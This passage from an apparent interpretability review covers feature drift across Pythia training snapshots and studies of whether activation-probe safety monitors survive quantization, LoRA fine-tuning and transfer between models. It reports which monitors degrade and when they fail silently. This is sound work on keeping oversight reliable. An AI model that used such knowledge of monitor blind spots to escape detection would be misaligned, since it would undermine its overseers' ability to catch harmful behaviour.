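Crosscoders can also compare more than two versions of a model. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained them on 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, taken between the start of training and step 143,000. Many features began to form around step 1,000. In the smaller model, most features' directions after that point were nearly at right angles to their directions before it. They then turned more slowly, and the final directions still resembled those just after step 1,000. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the snapshots.

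Because each crosscoder latent has the same activation at every snapshot, Ge and colleagues could see changes in a latent's direction but not in when it fired. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven points in training and matched latents that fired on the same tokens. They focused on about 50 long-lasting latents in each of two Pythia models. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, these latents' firing patterns already correlated highly with their final patterns, but their directions were about as similar to their final directions as random ones would be.

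Stecher and colleagues selected these latents partly for stable firing, so their stability is less surprising than their change in direction. Replacing the latents' final directions in Pythia-160M with their directions from step 1,000 raised cross-entropy loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the latents altogether (0.90). A label from an early snapshot could therefore still be right long after an alarm based on the early direction had become useless.

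### Monitors after a model update

The most direct measurements of how detectors become less reliable over time come from probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. A linear probe reads one fixed direction, so, like a latent in a tied dictionary, it can fail when the direction that represents the property drifts.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes. The score is AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample:

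| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing weights at lower precision (8-bit or 4-bit) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all updates, 57% of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes for refusals. Few refusal probes lost that much even though some of the fine-tuning targeted refusals, so knowing what the developer meant to change isn't enough to predict which probes will fail.

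AUC is itself an average, and it understates the harm to a probe that must raise few false alarms. The high-stakes probes had a median loss of only 0.014 in AUC. But at a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of negative examples, the median share of positive examples they detected fell by about 12 percentage points.

The updated models still contained most of the information. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels, by running both versions of the model on the same text and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. All 111 cases that needed repair met Duan's fairly lenient standard of recovering half of the loss or reaching an AUC of 0.70. Typical results were much better. Probes for private information returned to AUCs between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with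 0.855 before the updates.

This favors direction drift over feature loss as the main cause. That is encouraging for crosscoders, which can follow such drift, but a team would still have to retrain or extend the crosscoder after the update. A map that fits most activations well could also miss a rare feature.

Another approach is to describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) join the activations from all layers into one long vector and measure its angle to the vectors for 300 or 600 reference inputs. A probe trained on these angles can be used on another model without retraining. Across the main groups of tasks, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, on average. Probes trained on these angles also held up better than standard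 probes when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on refusals.

The average again hides complete failures. A transferred probe that predicts whether a model will solve a math problem scored 52.4% on GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing would score 50%. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached about 78.5%, so the model represented the property, but the transferred probe failed to detect it. Bakker and Louizos did not find a way to predict such failures.

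These studies test probes, and there seems to be no study of how often a shared dictionary has caused a missed warning. SharedSAE's latents had similar labels in four models but only partly similar effects, which shows a risk but not how often an alarm would fail. A direct test would set one alarm on a shared latent and another on a latent from a dedicated SAE, at the same layer and in the same version of the model. With both alarms at the same false-alarm rate, researchers could count the dangerous cases that only the dedicated one caught. They would need a second dedicated SAE with a different seed as a control. They would also need to construct many of the test cases, because finding 1,000 natural examples of a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 tokens takes about 100 million tokens.
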